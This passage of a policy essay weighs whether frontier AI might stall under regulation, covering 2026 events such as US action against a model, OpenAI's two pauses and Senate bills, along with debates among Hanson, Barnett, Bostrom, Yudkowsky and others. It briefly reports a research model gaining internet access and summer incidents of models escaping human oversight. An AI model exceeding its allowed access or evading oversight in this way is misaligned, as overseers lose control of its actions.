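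The episode made American practice stricter, but other governments didn't copy it. The US government was trying to keep a powerful tool from foreigners, and some European lawmakers responded that Europe needed its own AI. The case still shows that officials can act quickly under existing powers, without waiting for Congress or a worldwide consensus.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused some of its work twice that year. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains such models without a live internet connection and can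 stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

These were one company's decisions, and neither led to a halt across the industry. They resemble the recombinant DNA pause of 1974 on a small scale. OpenAI's new precautions remain, which is how a ratchet starts, but the company can still remove any that prove too costly, which it couldn't do if a regulator required them.

### Congress, the midterms and Beijing

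By September American elites were much closer to agreeing that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would have given AI companies a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps. The negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models, and their draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

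The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. They cited incidents over the summer in which models had escaped human oversight. Even Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. In October Politico published a bill the company had been circulating, which would require officials to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a release.

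But the bipartisan talks had lost momentum by the end of September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. In October Democrats proposed their own plans, including one to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

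This fits poorly with Hanson's account of Covid, in which officials gave way within weeks once elites agreed. One possible answer is that health authorities already had the power to act, whereas tighter AI rules needed a new law. The United States has no AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so elites have no single regulator to press and there is no licensing process to tighten after each scare. A power to block models would begin to change that. Congress could write it as an emergency measure that officials seldom use or as a requirement that every new model get approval.

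Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI decided few races but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The American and Chinese presidents decided in May to start a dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. They formally established it in September, with the next exchange planned for November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) adds that they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, after weeks in which prominent people had called for stricter regulation.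 The two governments responded quickly to elite opinion, but their agreements don't restrict anyone.

Bessent said that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action. They still disagreed about civilian AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders there that he opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, while Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control.

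A column in The Irish Times, *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, calls for a kind of disarmament treaty between the United States and China, though its author expects regulation to fail. It cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who argues that Washington leaves its AI companies unregulated largely because it is racing China, so an agreement with China would have to come first. The June order on Fable shows that Washington can restrain an American company without such an agreement. But Ferguson's argument is more persuasive for a pause of many years, during which each government would fear that the other was still working in secret.

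### No stall by December 2026

Frontier AI had not stalled by December 2026. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, the best score rose from 8% in early 2025 to 74.2%, with the newer model allowed to use tools. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

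These results show that public alarm and the rules of 2023 were not enough to stop AI. They are much weaker evidence against Barnett's forecast, which has no deadline. Suppose someone in late 2023 put the chance of an indefinite pause at 30%, the middle of Barnett's range, and thought it equally likely to begin at any time in the next 20 years. Three years without a pause should lower that estimate only to about 27%. If the same person had expected any pause to begin within five years, the estimate should fall to about 15%.

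Fast progress isn't strong evidence that a technology won't stall. American nuclear power was progressing fast before it stalled after 1973. Fast progress in AI could even make a pause more likely, if it leads to an accident that changes elite opinion within a month. But it also gives more people a reason to resist a pause, since more companies and governments depend on AI every year.

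## Would a stall be a loss or a relief? Accelerationists, Hanson and safety advocates

People who expect AI to cure diseases think a stall would mean deaths that AI could have prevented, while those who expect AI to kill everyone think a stall would save lives. They therefore disagree mostly about what AI will do, but also about how much people not yet born should matter and what governments would have to do to keep a long halt in place.

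### Andreessen and the lives AI might save

In October 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths and that allowing those deaths was "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). His list of ideas he considers hostile, quoted by 404 Media, includes "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) and the precautionary principle. In its strictest form, that principle forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. Andreessen believes it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, an effort he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

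His history is doubtful, since the principle is usually traced to West German air-pollution policy in the early 1970s. Precaution has also sometimes come too late. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, but drivers kept burning it for another half-century.

A commentary in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI might end. Most advocates of a pause do want to stop only the most capable general models. But if those models turn out to be the best medical researchers, stopping them would also delay cures. Calling that delay "murder" also assumes that AI would save more people than it killed, which is what the two sides disagree about.

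Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept much of the accelerationists' nuclear history. They think cheaper nuclear power could have prevented air pollution that has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people early. But they point out that nuclear fission also produced bombs, which nobody wants sold freely. They argue that if AI becomes as important to armies as they expect, governments will regulate it somehow.

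### Hanson on changes that people blocked

Hanson returned to the subject in a 2026 blog post, arguing that most of the many huge changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented in some way. He says the people who feared the newest change had usually welcomed earlier ones, and that large regions where they managed to block it did quite badly on average. So he wants concrete reasons to think AI is worse than earlier changes, and he finds the usual ones (its speed, its ability to lie, the jobs it will take) either mistaken or too ordinary. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants, formed from human writing, and thinks we should expect them to disagree with us and to win their conflicts with us. He grants that they might kill us but doesn't expect it.

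One reader replied that many species have lost out to close relatives during evolution. Hanson answered that expecting an event means giving it more than a 50% chance. That justifies his wording, but a 10% chance of extinction would still be a strong reason for caution.

Another reader suggested that opponents of a change usually win when they are right. If so, the changes that went ahead were better than the average proposed change, and their good record is weaker evidence about the next one. "Usually" overstates how often opponents win when they are right, but historians can't count the disasters that people prevented by stopping a dangerous technology.

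A third objection is that Hanson's evidence comes from individual regions, while the proposal is to halt AI everywhere. A region that blocks a technology can see what its neighbours gain and copy them later. After a worldwide halt there would be no neighbour to copy, so a mistaken halt could last longer and fewer people would notice the mistake. But part of a region's loss comes from falling behind its rivals, and a worldwide halt would avoid that part.

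Hanson also writes that no committee has ever waited until a big change looked good and then allowed it, and that committees have typically just kept blocking. Recombinant DNA is a fair counterexample, because biologists resumed their work once they had agreed on precautions. Drug regulators do something similar for one product at a time. But neither group had to police the whole world, and Hanson is alarmed by the powers a committee would need to do that. When a reader asked what had ever been blocked indefinitely, he named nuclear energy. The reader listed the reactors now running in five countries. Hanson replied that "the potential was vastly larger", but by that standard most technologies have been blocked.

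Instead of a pause, Hanson would insure workers against losing their jobs to AI and make modest use of legal liability to deter the worst outcomes. Liability fits his theory of how stalls happen, because courts assign blame after an accident and no official has to risk a career by allowing the technology beforehand. It works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and no one would be left to sue after human extinction. Courts could partly make up for this by adding heavy penalties for small accidents that resemble the large ones. Barnett prefers compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems, but licensing would again make officials risk their careers by approving the technology.

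### What researchers would learn during a pause

Hanson thinks a pause would teach us little, because most of what we know about AI comes from using it. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a fuller version of this argument in a 2023 online debate about pausing. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, depends on trying a method, seeing where it fails and correcting it. A pause would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thinks this would have resembled the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general AI system to study and so wrote theory, much of which she considers useless or misleading. Another participant objected that some of the early theory had been right, and had even described roughly where the field later went.

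She also shared Barnett's worry that computing power would build up during a pause. By her figures, companies could buy 16 times as much for the same money after ten years. If they could all use it at once, AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its faults. Lifting the pause gradually would help, as would limits on chips, which most proposals at the time left out.

Her first argument has weakened since 2023. If a pause began now, researchers could study models far more capable than GPT-4. OpenAI also improved its containment around the time of its autumn pause, so a developer can fix things while training is stopped. But the company knew what to fix because a model had just reached the internet.

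### Would a long pause need a police state?

Barnett's main objection to an indefinite pause is what it would take to enforce. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers, and eventually the exchange of ideas about algorithms, which most countries treat as free speech. Countries that refused to join might have to be forced. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that the damage could outlast that state. As an example of such lasting effects, he notes that East Germans still vote for socialists more often than West Germans do. He would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thinks the arguments for expecting one are too abstract.

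Others in the debate replied that people would give up the pause long before they accepted tyranny. Scott Alexander argued similarly that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and that voters who dislike AI would still not let inspectors near their laptops. This is a good answer to the fear of dictatorship, but it is discouraging for anybody who wants a long pause, since it implies that the pause would collapse.

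Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on nuclear power and other stopped technologies, thinks ordinary regulation with wide support might last longer than a police state. He argues that any institution that lasts for centuries has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and that a police state will fall once its own elite stops believing in it. This is close to Hanson's theory, in which shared opinion mostly enforces the rules. Heninger's precedents lasted up to about 50 years, so he thinks they are useful for judging a pause of a century but not one of a thousand years. Barnett accepts that a regulatory ratchet might hold AI back for 50 years without a police state, so he and Heninger disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

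### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would welcome a halt. Yudkowsky (2023), in *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, rejected a six-month pause as far too short. He thinks that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and that a fatal mistake on the first attempt would leave nobody alive to try again. The online version, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, calls for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for armies. He might exempt AI trained only on biology, but would drop the exemption if it caused any difficulty. Under his plan, governments would track every advanced chip, lower the limit on training as algorithms improved, and be willing to bomb an illegal data centre.

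Readers argued about the bombing. One noted that Israel had struck nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another answered that China, unlike those two targets, has nuclear weapons. A third said the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, as Yudkowsky does, but was insane for someone who put it below 20%.

Researchers at his institute have since drafted a more diplomatic version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training and ban dangerous research while letting people keep using today's safe AI. The researchers admit that the political will doesn't yet exist.

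Alexander agrees with accelerationists that blocking nuclear power was a mistake and that new technology is usually an excellent bet, but he is more cautious about AI because he says a gambler should never stake everything on one bet, however good. Suppose a coin toss triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. Someone who stakes everything on each of ten tosses would end up with about 58 times the starting money on average, but has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of ending up with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow fastest over many bets, the gambler would stake a quarter of their money each time. Society loses part of its stake if a reactor fails, but might lose all of it if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) does.

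Alexander's readers pointed out that AI research is already a series of small bets, which can grow or shrink as results come in, and that opponents of nuclear power had once thought it could end the world. The rule is sound, but it doesn't help anyone decide which technologies can destroy everything. Alexander guessed that AI had a 20% chance of doing so, and that without AI, civilisation had a better than even chance of collapsing or badly decaying within a century. He therefore favours only short, carefully designed pauses.

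Heninger thinks Alexander is far too gloomy about a world without AI. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have about a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity's prospects this century, which is serious but far below 50%. He also suggests imagining how someone in 1978 would have reacted to hearing that the next reactor America started would not open until 2023. That person might have guessed at a nuclear war or a dictatorship, but the cause was a regulatory ratchet in one industry, while others kept growing, though probably somewhat more slowly. He expects strict AI rules to have similarly dull results. The comparison is reassuring about dictatorship but less so about the size of the loss, because coal and gas could replace the missing reactors, though they polluted the air, and nothing obvious would replace an AI that could cure ageing.

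### What ten years of delay would cost

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.73%. If we assume, as a deliberately simple illustration, that AI would end all those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of about 7% of the people now alive. On that count alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 7 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% couldn't justify the delay this way, because even eliminating the risk would lower it by only 5 points.

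| Deaths AI would prevent | Whose lives count | Cut in extinction risk that justifies ten years' delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | People now alive | 7.3 points |
| A tenth | People now alive | 0.7 points |
| All | Also ten future people for each person now alive | 0.7 points |
| A tenth | Also ten future people for each person now alive | 0.07 points |

If the calculation counts enough future people, deaths during the delay hardly matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued two decades ago that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of over ten million years. Barnett objects that this argument treats living people as replaceable and assumes that whoever is around after so long would build a future as good as ours.

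A delay also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that AI might have removed. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that waiting tends to help if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and tends to hurt if it is low. Ord's estimate of the risk from pandemics works out to about a third of a percentage point per decade. If AI would eliminate that risk, a ten-year delay would also have to lower the risk from AI by enough to offset it, no matter how many future people are counted.

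In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people already alive. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. If people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence could give them 1,400, launching it at once raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. If it would add only 20 years, that threshold falls to 33%.

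Few people would wait forever or launch at once, so he also works out how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk:

Best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction today and r is the rate at which it falls. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years. But most people alive today are young and will die late, so the actual rate is only 0.73%. The difference is large when the risk falls by 10% a year:

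| Risk of extinction today | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate | Best delay at the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The times in the last column are somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages. Even so, Bostrom's preference for short delays depends a good deal on a death rate more than three times the real one. His more elaborate models, which allow for impatience, a better quality of life and people's dislike of risk, use the same rate.

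*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* angered safety advocates. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He has also said that the 97% figure does not mean such a risk is acceptable.

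### Slowing down without getting stuck

Bostrom does favour a brief pause late in development. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. He would hurry to that point and wait there for some months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But people may not recognise that point when they reach it, a problem Alexander had noticed in similar proposals.

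Bostrom also warns that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". He suggests that, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrives, especially if they are neither old nor ill. Competition would normally limit the delay. If one leading company pauses, for example, its rivals soon catch up and the pause ends. A national moratorium can last longer, and he thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. The danger is greatest under a strict worldwide ban, because development could not continue anywhere.

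Elite convergence could produce something close to a worldwide ban without a treaty. Such a ban might be harder to end than one set by treaty, because no single authority could lift it. Bostrom's critics reply that most of the failures he lists are failures to pause properly, and that a real global pause should last until the world agrees that AI is safe or agrees to take the risk. Hanson and Barnett doubt that the world would ever agree on either.

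Winter and Bullock would rather have governments prepare to regulate than regulate heavily now. They want officials to hire experts, collect information from AI companies and obtain flexible legal powers. They would accept almost any cost to taxpayers for this, but very little cost to developers. They oppose a treaty banning frontier AI, and in April they thought it had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. The Fable order two months later is a good argument for preparation, because officials relied on powers meant for controlling exports.

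But a regulatory ratchet also depends on an agency with flexible powers and expert staff. Winter and Bullock themselves observe that rules are hard to change once a government has committed to them. Congress could reduce the danger by making any power to block models expire regularly unless lawmakers vote to renew it. Frightened lawmakers could still keep renewing it, much as Germany made a three-month reactor shutdown permanent.
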